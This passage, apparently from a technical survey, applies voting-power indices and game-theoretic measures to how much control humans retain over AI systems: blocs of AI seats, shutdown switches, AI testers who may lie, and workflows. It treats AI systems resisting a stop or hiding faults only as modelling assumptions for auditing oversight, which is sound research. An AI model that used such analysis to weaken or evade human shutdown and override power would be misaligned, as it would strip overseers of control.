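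*Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger 2018) models teams whose members follow a leader only with a certain probability. The same model can also describe AI seats that share a recommendation. If each seat follows it nine times out of ten and otherwise tosses a coin, the correlation between any two seats' votes is 0.81, and the AI seats split 14 per cent of the time. The humans' group power under the plain rule is then 0.14, much closer to the 0 they have when the AI seats vote as a bloc than to the 0.75 they have when those seats vote independently.

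Zwillinger also holds that a voter who is certain to vote one way has no power, because the others have nothing to negotiate about. Beisbart disagrees, arguing that members who never vote together still have the opportunity to do so, and that denying them that power confuses having it with using it. Beisbart's view is better for measuring what people and AI systems can force, because a human who always follows an AI system's advice could still refuse. If a single setting controls three AI seats, however, those seats cannot vote independently, so they still count as one participant.

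### When participants merge or split

When an index divides a fixed total among participants, splitting one participant into two can change the scores even if nobody gains or loses any ability. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three voters who have two votes each, one of whom splits into two voters with one vote each. The original voter scored 1/3 in every case, and the table shows the combined score of the two halves after the split.

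| Votes needed | Shapley–Shubik index after the split | Normalised Banzhaf index after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When six votes are needed, every voter has a veto. The split turns three veto holders into four with equal shares, and two of those shares belong to the same side. When five votes are needed, all three original voters also had to agree before the split. Afterward, the two undivided voters need only one of the halves, so either half can replace the other.

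Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting in two can at most double a participant's score on either index, but can reduce it by a much larger factor in a big committee. Suppose that releasing an AI model requires the consent of two humans and an AI reviewer, and that the operator replaces the reviewer with two copies that must both agree. The humans' combined share falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If the copies always vote alike, the humans can still do exactly what they could before, and their share changes only because the copies are counted separately. An operator could also exploit the five-vote case to make the AI side look weaker than it is. Counting participants by who controls them, rather than by seats or accounts, prevents both errors.

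Whether the members of a bloc gain individually from merging is a different question, and Felsenthal and Machover show that the answer depends on how the bloc decides its vote. If everyone outside the bloc votes by coin toss, a member's Banzhaf measure in the whole committee is the member's measure inside the bloc multiplied by the bloc's measure on the committee.

Suppose the three AI seats decide by majority among themselves and then all vote the same way. Each AI seat has a measure of 1/2 inside the bloc. Under the plain rule, the bloc has a measure of 1, so each AI seat's measure rises from 3/8 to 1/2 and each human's falls from 3/8 to 0. Under the human-consent rule, each AI seat's measure rises from 5/16 to 3/8 and each human's falls from 7/16 to 1/4. Under both rules, each AI seat gains even though the bloc's measure is smaller than the sum of the three seats' original measures.

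The two humans cannot both raise their Banzhaf measures by forming a bloc of their own, since Felsenthal and Machover prove that no bloc of two can do this for its members. If the humans agree to vote yes only when both want to, each has a measure of 1/2 inside the pair, and multiplying that by the pair's measure gives each human the same measure as before. By contrast, the humans' combined share on the Shapley–Shubik index rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when they unite against an AI bloc under the human-consent rule. This increase describes a stronger position in bargaining with the AI side, which can no longer win over one human and ignore the other, but it does not mean that either human will decide more votes.

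The humans' internal rule also affects the AI seats. *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (Randolph, Goktas and Greenwald, 2024) shows that multiplying Banzhaf measures down through several levels is reliable only if each body is balanced, meaning that however its members are split into two groups, exactly one group can carry a decision. A pair of humans who must both agree is not balanced, because neither can carry a decision alone. If both vote by coin toss, the pair says yes a quarter of the time. Under the human-consent rule with separate AI seats, an AI seat is decisive when the human pair says yes and the other two AI seats vote no. Its Banzhaf measure is 1/16, half of what we would get by treating the human pair as a single coin toss. If one human's yes were enough to commit the pair, the measure would be 3/16.

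## Scoring decisions with more than two outcomes

A simple game describes one yes-or-no question, but most organisations decide many questions, and a group may control some and not others. In the United States, a bill normally needs the approval of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, while the president appoints federal judges with the consent of the Senate alone. *Power Index Rankings in Bicameral Legislatures and the US Legislative System* (2017) models the passing of bills as a simple game and proves that power indices always rank the president first and a senator above a representative. That ranking covers only power over bills, so it doesn't reflect the House's lack of a vote on judges.

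To account for such differences, Karos and Peters score the whole effectivity function. They derive a class of indices from axioms, for finite and infinite sets of outcomes, and use the US legislative system as their example. They also obtain indices for spatial models of politics, which represent policies and politicians' positions as points in a space. Kong and Peters (2023), in *Power indices for networks, with applications to matching markets*, use effectivity functions to describe who can form or cut links in a network. They characterise a class of indices by four axioms: transfer, symmetry, a dummy property, and a neutrality condition for networks.

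Effectivity functions are harder to work with than simple games because combining two of them may not give another effectivity function. Suppose Ann alone chooses the film under one procedure and Ben alone chooses it under another. If we combined the procedures by giving each person everything they could force under either one, Ann and Ben could force two different films at once, which no procedure allows. Shapley required a player's score in the sum of two games to equal the sum of the player's scores in each, a property called additivity. Keiding, who considered how to extend the Shapley value to effectivity functions, noted that one must first work out what additivity means for them.

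### One score per issue, then an average

We can avoid this difficulty by scoring each issue separately. For each target set X, we take the simple game v_X, calculate participant i's score in it, and then average the scores using weights that sum to 1:

Score of i = Σ w_X × φᵢ(v_X)

Here w_X is the weight of target X and φᵢ is the Shapley–Shubik index, although the Banzhaf measure works equally well. Each target must be possible but not certain. Ann and Ben no longer cause a problem, because a game in which either of them can force film A is an ordinary simple game, even if it isn't proper.

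In this simplified example, each chamber of Congress votes as a bloc and Congress cannot override the president's veto. The last column gives bills and judges equal weight.

| | A bill becomes law | A judge takes office | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Senate | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| President | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/12 |

The average still satisfies the null player, symmetry and transfer axioms, and the Shapley–Shubik shares still sum to 1. If one rule changes, only the scores on the issues it affects need recalculating.

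Now suppose that a human bloc and an AI bloc run a data centre together, and that an analyst lists ten issues of equal weight. The humans alone can force the outcome on six of them, three need both sides, and the AI systems alone can force the last. With two blocs, the score on each issue is 0, 1/2 or 1, so the humans' average is:

(6 × 1 + 3 × 1/2 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.75

This number depends on how the analyst divided the data centre's work into issues. Suppose the issue that the AI systems control is buying equipment, and a second analyst lists servers and cooling units as separate issues. If the eleven resulting issues have equal weight, the humans' score falls to 7.5/11, or 0.68, although nobody has gained or lost any ability.

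| Issue that the analyst splits in two | Humans' score with eleven equal weights |
|---|---|
| One the humans control | 8.5/11 = 0.77 |
| One that needs both sides | 8/11 = 0.73 |
| One the AI systems control | 7.5/11 = 0.68 |

If the two new issues instead share the weight of the old one, the score stays at 0.75 as long as the same side controls both. It can still change if the split reveals something new, such as a part that the humans can settle alone within an issue that seemed to need both sides. If that part carries half of the issue's weight and the rest still needs both sides, the humans' score rises to 0.775. This change is welcome because the finer list describes the data centre more accurately.

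### Why equal weights don't solve the problem

Giving every possible target set the same weight can hide the most important ability in the table. An analyst might do this to avoid choosing issues, since equal weights seem neutral.

Suppose the server in the earlier example can still keep running, restart or switch off, but an AI system strikes out one option and a human then picks from the remaining two. The AI system may not strike out "switch off", so the human can force a switch-off alone. Keeping the server running or restarting it takes both sides, because the AI system can strike out either option and the human can refuse to pick it.

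| Target | Who can force it | Human's score |
|---|---|---|
| The server switches off | The human alone | 1 |
| The server keeps running | Only both together | 1/2 |
| The server restarts | Only both together | 1/2 |

The opposite targets, such as "the server does not switch off", have the same scores. The human sees the AI system's move before choosing, so a side can block an outcome here exactly when it can force the opposite. Each target and its opposite therefore give dual games. The human's average over all six targets is therefore 2/3. It would be 1/2 if the AI system could strike out any option, so the guaranteed switch-off adds 1/6.

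Now suppose the analyst notices that the AI system also chooses when a restart takes place, either at once or at night, and lists these as two outcomes. The average over all target sets falls to 4/7. In general, if there are m outcomes besides "switch off" and the AI system chooses among all the restart times, the human's score is:

2ᵐ⁻¹ / (2ᵐ − 1)

To see why, take the target from each pair of opposites that includes "switch off". There are 2ᵐ − 1 of these, excluding the set of all outcomes, which is certain. The human can force every one by switching the server off. The AI system can also force every one except "switch off" alone, because it can steer towards another outcome in the set and leave the human to choose between that and switching off. The human therefore scores 1 on "switch off" alone and 1/2 on each of the other targets.

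With ten possible restart times, m is 11 and the score is 0.5002. The human can still switch off the server at any moment, but that guarantee now counts for almost nothing because more than two thousand targets about restart times outweigh it. If the human chose between the two restart times instead, the score would be 5/7 rather than 4/7. The index should reflect who chooses the time, but it gives that detail too much weight.

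### What could justify the weights

Weights have to come from outside the effectivity function, which lists what coalitions can force but not how much any of it matters. One option is to weight each decision by how often it arises, which is easy to find in an organisation's records. This is reasonable for routine work such as approving code changes, but it is a bad choice for emergencies, because an organisation that has never had to shut down its main system would give the shutdown a weight of zero.

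Another source of weights is the harm that a wrong decision would do. An analyst could ask the people affected to divide 100 points among the issues before anyone calculates a score. The order matters because an operator who knew the scores could pick weights that make the humans look powerful. People will disagree about the stakes, and a single average hides that disagreement.

Finding out which weights would change the conclusion is often more informative. In the data centre with ten issues, suppose the issue that the AI systems control has weight w and the other nine share the rest equally. The humans' score is then 7.5(1 − w)/9, which falls below 1/2 once w exceeds 0.4. Few people would give 40 per cent of the total weight to the purchase of equipment, but many would give that much to whether the AI systems can copy themselves to other machines.

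If the humans score at least as high under one design as under another on every issue, their weighted average is also at least as high, whatever the weights. If one design is better on some issues and worse on others, which one has the higher average depends on the weights, and the analyst should say so.

The average can also be high when humans control many small issues but have lost control of one that matters more than all of them. Humans who control nine trivial issues but have no say over a tenth, whether to shut the AI systems down, score 0.9. A report should therefore give the scores on critical issues separately.

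### Abilities that people cannot use together

Even well-chosen weights can mislead if the list covers only single issues. Suppose an AI system decides two requests every day, one for money and one for data access, and a human supervisor sees both decisions but can override only one. The supervisor can force approval or rejection of either request, but can't always force the outcomes of both. When each issue is scored separately, the supervisor still scores 1 on both and the AI system scores 0, which looks like complete human control.

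But the supervisor can't force both requests to be approved, since the AI system may reject both and the supervisor can overturn only one rejection. The AI system can't force it alone either, so the target "both requests succeed" gives each side 1/2. The effectivity function contains this information, but the analyst loses it by scoring each request alone. Human reviewers often have limited time or can intervene only a limited number of times, so a list of issues for an oversight system should include some combinations.

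### Several levels of approval

Some decisions have more than two ordered outcomes, such as rejection, a limited trial and full approval. Members may also be able to abstain or express partial support. *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index for games with several levels* (Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem, 2020) studies (j, k) simple games, in which each member chooses one of j levels of support and the group reaches one of k levels of approval. The group reaches the lowest level of approval if every member gives the lowest support and the highest level if every member gives the highest support, and more support never lowers the result. When j = k = 2, this is an ordinary simple game.

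The Shapley–Shubik index for these games is calculated from a roll call in random order, in which each member is equally likely to choose any level. Each vote may narrow the range of results still possible, and a member's index is the average share of the original range that their vote removes. Suppose a human may approve a proposal, reject it or abstain, and an AI reviewer's vote decides the result only if the human abstains. If the human votes first, the human settles the result two times out of three and otherwise leaves it to the AI reviewer. If the AI reviewer votes first, the human always settles it. The human's index is therefore (2/3 + 1)/2 = 5/6 and the AI reviewer's is 1/6. If the human couldn't abstain, the AI reviewer would be a dummy. Kurz and colleagues show that efficiency, symmetry, transfer and the null player axiom no longer single out the index when there are more than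 two levels, but that they do with one further axiom. The method needs ordered outcomes, so it wouldn't suit a choice among three unrelated vendors.

### Counting the outcomes within one person's reach

Instead of counting swings, one can count how many outcomes a person could bring about. Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, start from a procedure in which people report their preferences and a rule f turns the reports into an outcome. Person i's menu is the set of outcomes that i could obtain by changing only i's own report:

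Mᵢ(R₋ᵢ) = all the outcomes f(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ), as Rᵢ runs over every report i could make

Here R₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's reports, which stay fixed. In a yes-or-no vote, the menu contains both outcomes if i is decisive and only one if not, so:

Expected size of the menu = 1 + probability that i is decisive

The standard indices are probabilities of being decisive, so in this case the menu gives the same information. When the example committee votes by coin toss under the human-consent rule, H1's menu has an average size of 1 + 7/16, or 23/16. Basteck and Lojkine also prove that if everyone's preferences are independent and uniformly random, the expected size of a menu equals the number of possible outcomes times the probability of getting one's favourite. For H1, that is 2 × 23/32, which again equals 23/16. With two outcomes, their result is Penrose's relation between the probability of being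 decisive and the probability of being on the winning side.

Menus are more useful when there are many outcomes. Suppose the five members of the example committee each propose how many whole hours an AI system may run unsupervised, and the committee adopts the middle proposal. If H2 proposes 2 hours and the three AI seats propose 6, 8 and 9, H1 can obtain 6, 7 or 8 hours, so H1's menu has three outcomes. If the AI seats all propose 8 hours, the result is 8 whatever H1 proposes, so H1's menu has only one outcome. The two humans acting together also have a menu, which contains every whole number from 6 to 9 in the first case but still only 8 in the second.

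Basteck and Lojkine separate a person's influence over their own situation, which they call freedom, from power over others. In one of their examples, three people take turns choosing one of three objects, a, b and c. The second and third people both like a best and c least. The first person can have any object, so their freedom is 3. If the first person takes a, the second gets b, and otherwise the second gets a. The first person's menu for the second is {a, b}, which has size 2. This distinction doesn't arise on a committee whose decisions affect everyone, but it would be useful if AI systems and people shared a limited supply of computing time.

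Some rules for assigning one object to each person are efficient and can't be manipulated by any group that misreports its preferences. If preferences are random, the average size of a menu under any such rule is (n + 1)/2, where n is the number of people. With three people the average is 2 whatever their preferences, so these rules differ only in how they distribute freedom. If people choose in a fixed order, one person's choice can switch another person between at most two objects, but the order settles in advance who has the most freedom. If everyone starts with one object and they trade, each person can sometimes choose any object, but one person can sometimes determine entirely what another gets. With four or more people, no such rule avoids both drawbacks.

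The framework covers only strategy-proof procedures, in which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Adopting the middle proposal qualifies if each member has an ideal number of hours and likes a result less the further it is from that number. The strike-out procedure for the server doesn't qualify, because the AI system's best choice of what to strike out depends on what the human would pick. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if people may rank three or more attainable outcomes in any way, the only strategy-proof procedures without a random element let one person dictate the result. The framework therefore doesn't cover most ordinary votes among several options.

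The reason for this restriction is Itai Sher's argument, cited by Basteck and Lojkine, that measures based on decisiveness overestimate voters' freedom of choice when a vote among several options can be manipulated. But a menu's size also depends on how we describe the outcomes. If the committee could set the limit in half-hours, H1's three options between 6 and 8 hours would become five. Basteck and Lojkine partly address this by merging outcomes if a person would be indifferent between them under every possible preference. That wouldn't help here, since a member may care about half an hour.

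A person's menu also depends on what the others report, so their average menu depends on how likely each set of reports is. The effectivity function is stricter, because it includes an ability only if it works whatever the others do.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, also count what a person can bring about, but for a different purpose. They want an AI system to choose its actions so as to increase human power, without needing to know what any human actually wants. Their measure covers a wide set of possible goals, each of which is a set of states of the world. For each goal g, the AI system estimates the probability V(g) that the human would attain it if the human pursued it. The human's power, in bits, is:

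W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals, and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1, usually 2. If the human can be sure of attaining whichever of k goals they choose, the sum is k and the power is log₂ k. Two such goals give 1 bit and four give 2 bits.

Setting ζ above 1 rewards reliability. A human who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 2 and therefore 1 bit of power. A human who can choose between two coin tosses with different possible results can reach any of four goals with probability 1/2. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so the human has 0 bits of power on this measure.

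In a follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms, using a discounted probability so that goals attained later count for less. They first require that a comparison between two situations not depend on goals that are equally attainable in both. Together with some basic conditions, this means that power must be based on a sum with one term for each goal. The preference for reliability makes each term grow faster than the probability. Delaying every goal equally must not change which of two situations gives more power, so each term must be the probability raised to a fixed exponent. Finally, they require that power over two unrelated situations add up, which gives the logarithm. For example, a person with two sure options in one situation and four in another has eight combinations to choose from, and log₂ 8 = log₂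 2 + log₂ 4.

The server example shows how this measure differs from an average of indices. The three possible goals are that the server keeps running, restarts or switches off. We set ζ to 2, ignore discounting, and assume that the human always picks their goal if it is available.

| What the AI system may strike out | What it does | Human's average index | Human's power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
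| Any option | Strikes out one at random | 1/2 | 0.42 |
| Anything but "switch off" | Strikes out one of the other two at random | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| Anything but "switch off" | Always strikes out "restart" | 2/3 | 1 |

In the second row, the human is sure to attain a switch-off and has an even chance of attaining each other goal, so the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5. In the third row, two goals are certain and one is impossible, so the sum is 2. The rules and the index are the same in both rows. Only the AI system's behaviour differs, and the human has more power in bits when that behaviour is predictable.

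The measure depends on the list of goals much as the average depends on the list of issues. In the third row, the human can choose between running and switching off. Suppose the analyst distinguishes a switch-off that saves the server's logs from one that deletes them, and the AI system decides at random which one happens. The human can then reach one goal with certainty and each of the other two with probability 1/2, so the score drops from 1 bit to 0.58. If the human could choose whether to save the logs, the score would rise to 1.58.

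Heitzig and Potham also combine the power of several humans into one number, and they do so in a way that discourages an AI system from favouring a few of them:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW)

This sum runs over the humans, and a larger ξ (xi) gives more weight to those with little power. With ξ = 1, two humans with 1 bit each have a combined score of 0. If one of them loses that bit, the combined score is below 0 no matter how much power the other gains. By contrast, the Shapley–Shubik share of a human group is the same whether its members hold equal power or one of them holds all of it.

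Heitzig and Potham cautiously suggest that increasing human power might be a safer objective for AI systems than maximising a utility function directly. They expect that such a system would, among other benefits, follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. Whether it would do so depends on its model of the world and of human behaviour, which supplies all the probabilities in the formula. An AI system with a poor model could reduce people's real options while its calculations showed an increase.

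The more serious limitation for measuring enforcement power is that the formula uses the AI system's expected behaviour. Suppose an AI system alone controls a power plant and reliably carries out whichever of four plans the operator asks for. The operator has 2 bits of power on this measure, but a Shapley–Shubik index of 0 for every target that the AI system can force alone. Both numbers are correct, because the operator gets what they ask for only as long as the AI system keeps obeying.

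An auditor could adapt the measure by replacing the AI system's expected behaviour with the worst it could do, so that a goal counts only if the human can force it. To predict how humans will act, the 2025 version similarly assumes that they expect the worst action the AI system hasn't ruled out by a commitment, but it doesn't use this assumption to score their power. With the auditor's change, none of the four plans would count for the operator of the power plant.

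## Scoring processes that unfold over time

An AI agent's task can take hundreds of steps, and people may be able to intervene in only a few of them. In principle, we can treat even a long process as a single choice, in which each participant picks a plan with an action for every situation they might face. But there are usually too many plans to list, since a participant with two options in each of 20 situations already has over a million. Researchers instead model the possible states of the process, the moves between them and who makes each move, and then work out which coalitions win.

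Winning has been defined in three ways for processes that unfold over time. Under the first definition, a coalition wins if its members' obeying a set of rules is enough to guarantee the goal. Under the second, it wins if it can guarantee the goal even when everyone else opposes it. Under the third, it wins if its members can carry out every step on some route to the goal. The same process can give quite different scores under these definitions, and only the second measures enforcement power.

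### Obeying a set of rules

In *Power in Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues (2009) studied rules that forbid certain actions in certain situations. A coalition wins if the process is sure to reach its goal when the coalition's members obey the rules, even if everyone else ignores them. Designers can treat a high score as a warning that the rules depend heavily on one participant.

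Suppose a software team has a human manager and two AI testers. The testers examine each update, and the manager, who cannot read the code, decides whether to cancel it. The rules require the testers to flag an update exactly when it is faulty, and the manager to cancel any update that either tester flags. The goal is that no faulty update goes live. This is guaranteed if and only if the manager and at least one tester follow the rules. If only the manager does, both testers may keep quiet about a fault, and if only the testers do, the manager may ignore their flags. The manager therefore scores 2/3 on the Shapley–Shubik index and 3/4 on the Banzhaf measure, while each tester scores 1/6 and 1/4.

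But the manager could also secure this goal alone by cancelling every update. The score therefore shows how much the rules rely on each participant, which may differ from what each could force by ignoring the rules.

This construction may not produce a simple game if the goal is that something remains possible, because more obedience can defeat that goal by removing options. If the goal is that something bad never happens, more obedience can only help, because it rules out some courses of events and adds none.

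### Giving everyone else's steps to an adversary

Mascle, Baier and colleagues (2021), in *Responsibility and verification*, drop the rules and allow any strategy. Their participants are the states of a system, and each state controls what happens next when the system is in it. A coalition of states wins if it can reach the goal even when an adversary controls all the other states and tries to prevent this. A state's importance is its Shapley–Shubik index in the resulting game. If participants take turns and see every move, the winning coalitions are the same as those the effectivity function would give.

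The next table applies both tests to the software team. It also adds a stricter goal, which the manager can't achieve by cancelling everything.

| Goal | What the coalition may do | Who can secure the goal | Manager's index | Each tester's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty update goes live | Obey the rules | Manager with at least one tester | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| No faulty update goes live | Anything | Manager alone | 1 | 0 |
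| The manager cancels the faulty updates and no others | Obey the rules | Only all three | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The manager cancels the faulty updates and no others | Anything | Manager with at least one tester | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The manager can achieve the stricter goal with either tester by believing that tester and disregarding the other, but no fixed rule works for both pairs. When the first tester flags an update and the second does not, the rule must side with one of them, and its response is wrong whenever that tester is lying. The adversary test therefore assumes that the members of a coalition know whom they can trust. For a human manager who can't tell which AI system is reliable, 2/3 is an overestimate of practical power.

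Mascle and colleagues illustrate their method with a system that tests a server. In the state *check*, the system sends a request, and the server answers correctly or fails. After a correct answer, the system moves to *ok*, where it can wait or start another test. The goal is to keep testing forever with only finitely many failures. Whoever controls *ok* can prevent further tests, and whoever controls the server can make it fail repeatedly. Achieving the goal requires control of both *ok* and the server, so each has an importance of 1/2.

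They then add a backup server, and *check* chooses which of the two servers to test. A coalition can now secure the goal if it contains *ok* and at least two of *check*, the original server and the backup. If it has both servers, it doesn't matter which one *check* chooses, and if it has *check* and one server, it can choose the server it controls.

| State | Importance with one server | Importance with a backup |
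|---|---|---|
| *ok* | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *check* | 0 | 1/6 |
| Original server | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Backup server | – | 1/6 |

The original server has two swings after the change, one when *ok* and *check* are already in the coalition and one when *ok* and the backup are. Each has a weight of 1/12, for a total of 1/6. The Banzhaf measures are 1/2 for *ok* and 1/4 for each of the others.

Mascle and colleagues compare importance with an older measure, the degree of responsibility, which is based only on the smallest coalition in which a state makes a difference. A version of that measure gives all four states 1/3, although only *ok* is necessary for the goal.

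Adding a backup server can also take an ability away from a coalition. With one server, *ok* and the server can secure the goal together. With a backup, they can't, because *check* may send every request to the backup, which may fail. Suppose humans control *ok* and the original server, while an AI system controls *check* and the backup. The humans' score is 1 before the backup is added and 1/2 afterward. The backup might make the service more reliable, but the humans now depend on the AI system's choice of server.

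This work shows that a participant who can never help secure the goal without a certain other participant is at most as important as that other participant. A human whose every intervention needs an AI system's cooperation therefore can't score higher than that system. The work also shows that replacing a goal with its opposite leaves every participant's importance unchanged, so an analyst still needs Coleman's measures to distinguish the power to start action from the power to stop it.

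### Scoring people, modules and moments

A participant usually controls more than one step. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024) therefore groups the states of a process into actors. In one example, a train approaches a station where one platform is closed. Alice controls the first two switches, Bob the next two and Charlie the last three. Alice can send the train to the open platform by herself, while Bob and Charlie can do it only together. Alice scores 2/3, and Bob and Charlie score 1/6 each.

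For the stricter goal, the software team's manager and the testers had the same scores as Alice, Bob and Charlie have in the train game, but the train game is the dual of theirs. The team could not meet that goal without the manager, whereas Bob and Charlie can succeed without Alice. Coleman's power to prevent is therefore 1 for the manager and 3/5 for Alice.

The actors can also be parts of a program. Baier and colleagues add a scheduler that decides which part acts next when several could, and they score it as a separate participant. A model of a team of AI agents might need to score the agent that assigns tasks in a similar way, because that agent may be able to determine the result without doing any of the tasks itself.

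The method can even score moments in time. In another example, Ada drives from Malmö to Västerås without knowing the way, and her passenger Rebeca knows the way but needs sleep. They leave at 8:00 and want to arrive by 20:00. The method treats each hour as an actor that controls all the choices made in that hour, and it gives positive scores only to 8:00, 9:00, 10:00 and 13:00. Rebeca can sleep during the other hours, because no turn Ada might take then affects whether they arrive by 20:00. At 13:00 they may be in Stockholm, where a wrong turn would take them towards the far north.

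The same calculation could help a supervisor who can't watch an AI agent throughout a long task. An hour that scores zero contains no choice that could affect the goal, whoever controls the other hours. But the score covers only the choices in the model, so the hour may still need watching if the agent can do something the modeller left out.

### Who could finish the work

Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues, in *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures* (2026), study workflows in which AI agents work alongside people or replace them. They represent each workflow as a Petri net, a diagram in which a step can happen once everything it needs has arrived. For each step, they list the agents who can perform it. A coalition wins if there is a route to the end of the workflow on which every step can be performed by at least one of its members.

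One of their workflows splits into two branches, and the agents must finish both before a final step. When all three agents can do everything, any of them can finish alone, and each scores 1/3 on both the Shapley–Shubik and the normalised Banzhaf index. In the skewed version, only agents 1 and 2 can do the first branch and only agent 3 can do the second, though all three can still split the work and join the results. Finishing then takes agent 3 and at least one of the others.

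| Index in the skewed version | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |

Marino and colleagues also tested workflows with three steps in a row. In one, all three agents can do the first two steps but only agent 1 can do the last. In another, the second step is also closed to agent 3. Agent 1 scores 1 and the others 0 in both workflows, because agent 1 can do every step alone. In the second workflow, the indices therefore give the same score to agent 2, who can do two steps, and agent 3, who can do only one. A simpler measure called usability, which counts the steps each agent can take part in, gives them 0.343 and 0.204.

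A human's score of this kind depends on skills as well as permissions. Suppose a report needs research, drafting and a signature. An AI system can do the research and drafting, but only a human editor may sign. If the editor can also research and draft, the editor can finish the report alone and scores 1, while the AI system scores 0. If the editor loses those skills, neither can finish without the other and each scores 1/2, even though the editor's formal authority hasn't changed.

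A coalition that can finish a task cannot always force the result. Suppose one AI agent writes an update, another deploys it, and a human can cancel it at any time before deployment. If a coalition wins whenever its members can do every step needed for the update to go live, the two AI agents win without the human. Each AI agent scores 1/2 and the human scores 0, the same as if there were no cancel button. If we instead assume that an adversary controls the button when the human is outside the coalition, the two AI agents lose, because the adversary can cancel the update. All three must then cooperate, and each scores 1/3.

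The definition can also understate what a coalition can force. If a bank must carry out every valid payment order, a treasurer who can issue one can force the payment. But the definition doesn't count the treasurer as winning alone, because the treasurer can't perform the bank's step.

Marino and colleagues assume that all agents are committed to the workflow and take every opportunity to act, though they acknowledge that real agents may not share the organisation's goals. This assumption excludes the situations in which people would need to overrule an AI system. The definition is better suited to questions about continuity, such as whether a hospital's staff could still admit and treat patients if its AI systems went offline.

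### When actions may fail

In all three constructions, a coalition either wins or loses. In practice, a radio link may drop out or a person may fail to reach a switch in time. We can allow for this by letting v(C) be the highest probability of reaching the goal that coalition C can guarantee:

v(C) = max over C's strategies of [min over the others' strategies of P(goal)]

Players outside the coalition are still assumed to choose the actions worst for it, while chance events have fixed probabilities that nobody controls. Naumov and Ros (2019), in *Strategic Coalitions in Stochastic Games*, extend coalition logic in a similar way, writing [C]ₚφ when C can avoid failure with probability at least p and make φ true whenever no failure occurs. In their example, one self-driving car is overtaking another when a truck appears ahead. Together, the two cars can complete the overtaking without a collision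 with probability 0.9. The overtaking car alone can't guarantee any positive probability of success, because the other car may accelerate too. They also prove that adding members to a coalition never lowers the probability it can guarantee.

Software can already compute these probabilities. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) describes how the program PRISM-games treats a coalition and everyone else as two opponents, one maximising the probability of the goal and the other minimising it. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) shows how to divide control between a person and a machine in such a model. In one example, a human operator decides whether a robot goes east or west, and the robot decides how fast.

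Suppose a human alone can guarantee that a machine stops with probability 0.7, and an AI system alone can guarantee it with probability 0.4. Together they are certain to stop it, and with neither trying to stop it, it keeps running. The Shapley–Shubik formula, which becomes the general Shapley value when v can take values between 0 and 1, averages each participant's contribution over the two joining orders:

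H: 1/2 × (0.7 − 0) + 1/2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.65

AI system: 1/2 × (0.4 − 0) + 1/2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.35

We can get the same result from ordinary simple games by setting a required probability of stopping and asking who can meet it.

| Required probability of stopping | Who can guarantee it | Human's score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.4 | Either alone | 1/2 |
| Above 0.4 and up to 0.7 | The human alone | 1 |
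| Above 0.7 | Only both together | 1/2 |

If we average over all requirements between 0 and 1, the human scores 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.65. But few people would accept an emergency stop that fails three times in ten. If a safety standard requires the stop to work with probability 0.99, the human alone doesn't meet it, and the row for that requirement is more useful than the average. A report should also give the 0.7, the chance that the human can stop the machine when the AI system resists.

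The probabilities also help with the earlier case, in which a supervisor can cut the power to only one of two servers and so can't force a shutdown. If the supervisor chooses a server by a coin toss that the AI system can't predict, the supervisor guarantees a shutdown with probability 1/2. The AI system can likewise guarantee that it keeps running with probability 1/2 by choosing its server at random. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the best guarantees of two opposing coalitions sum to 1 in a finite process, as long as the members of each coalition share and remember what they learn.

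The Shapley scores sum to the probability of reaching the goal that everyone together can guarantee, minus the probability of reaching it when everyone tries to prevent it. When chance plays a part, this sum can be less than 1. If faulty wiring makes one stop in ten fail whatever anyone does, the scores of 0.65 and 0.35 fall to 0.585 and 0.315. Unlike the ordinary Shapley–Shubik index, the graded version can show that both sides have lost power to chance.

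Marino and colleagues also test a probabilistic version on table football. A coalition's score is the probability that its players move the ball from defence to goal. With four defenders, four midfielders and two attackers, each attacker has a Shapley–Shubik score of 0.224 and each defender 0.052. When they add a second team, its players intercept passes with fixed probabilities. This can model an opponent of known strength, but it doesn't find the opponent's most damaging play, so the scores don't guarantee what a coalition can achieve.

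All these scores concern a single goal. If the participants instead earn different amounts and can pay one another to cooperate, an analyst may want to know how much each should receive. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) derives these amounts from what each coalition can threaten to do to the rest. The amounts are closer to shares of a prize than to measures of influence over an outcome.

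### Ability and responsibility

After an accident, people usually want to know who was responsible, and a score of ability doesn't show this. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) distinguish forward responsibility, which depends on everything that could happen, from backward responsibility, which depends on what actually happened. Forward responsibility for an outcome is a Shapley–Shubik index of the power to prevent it, so it measures ability.

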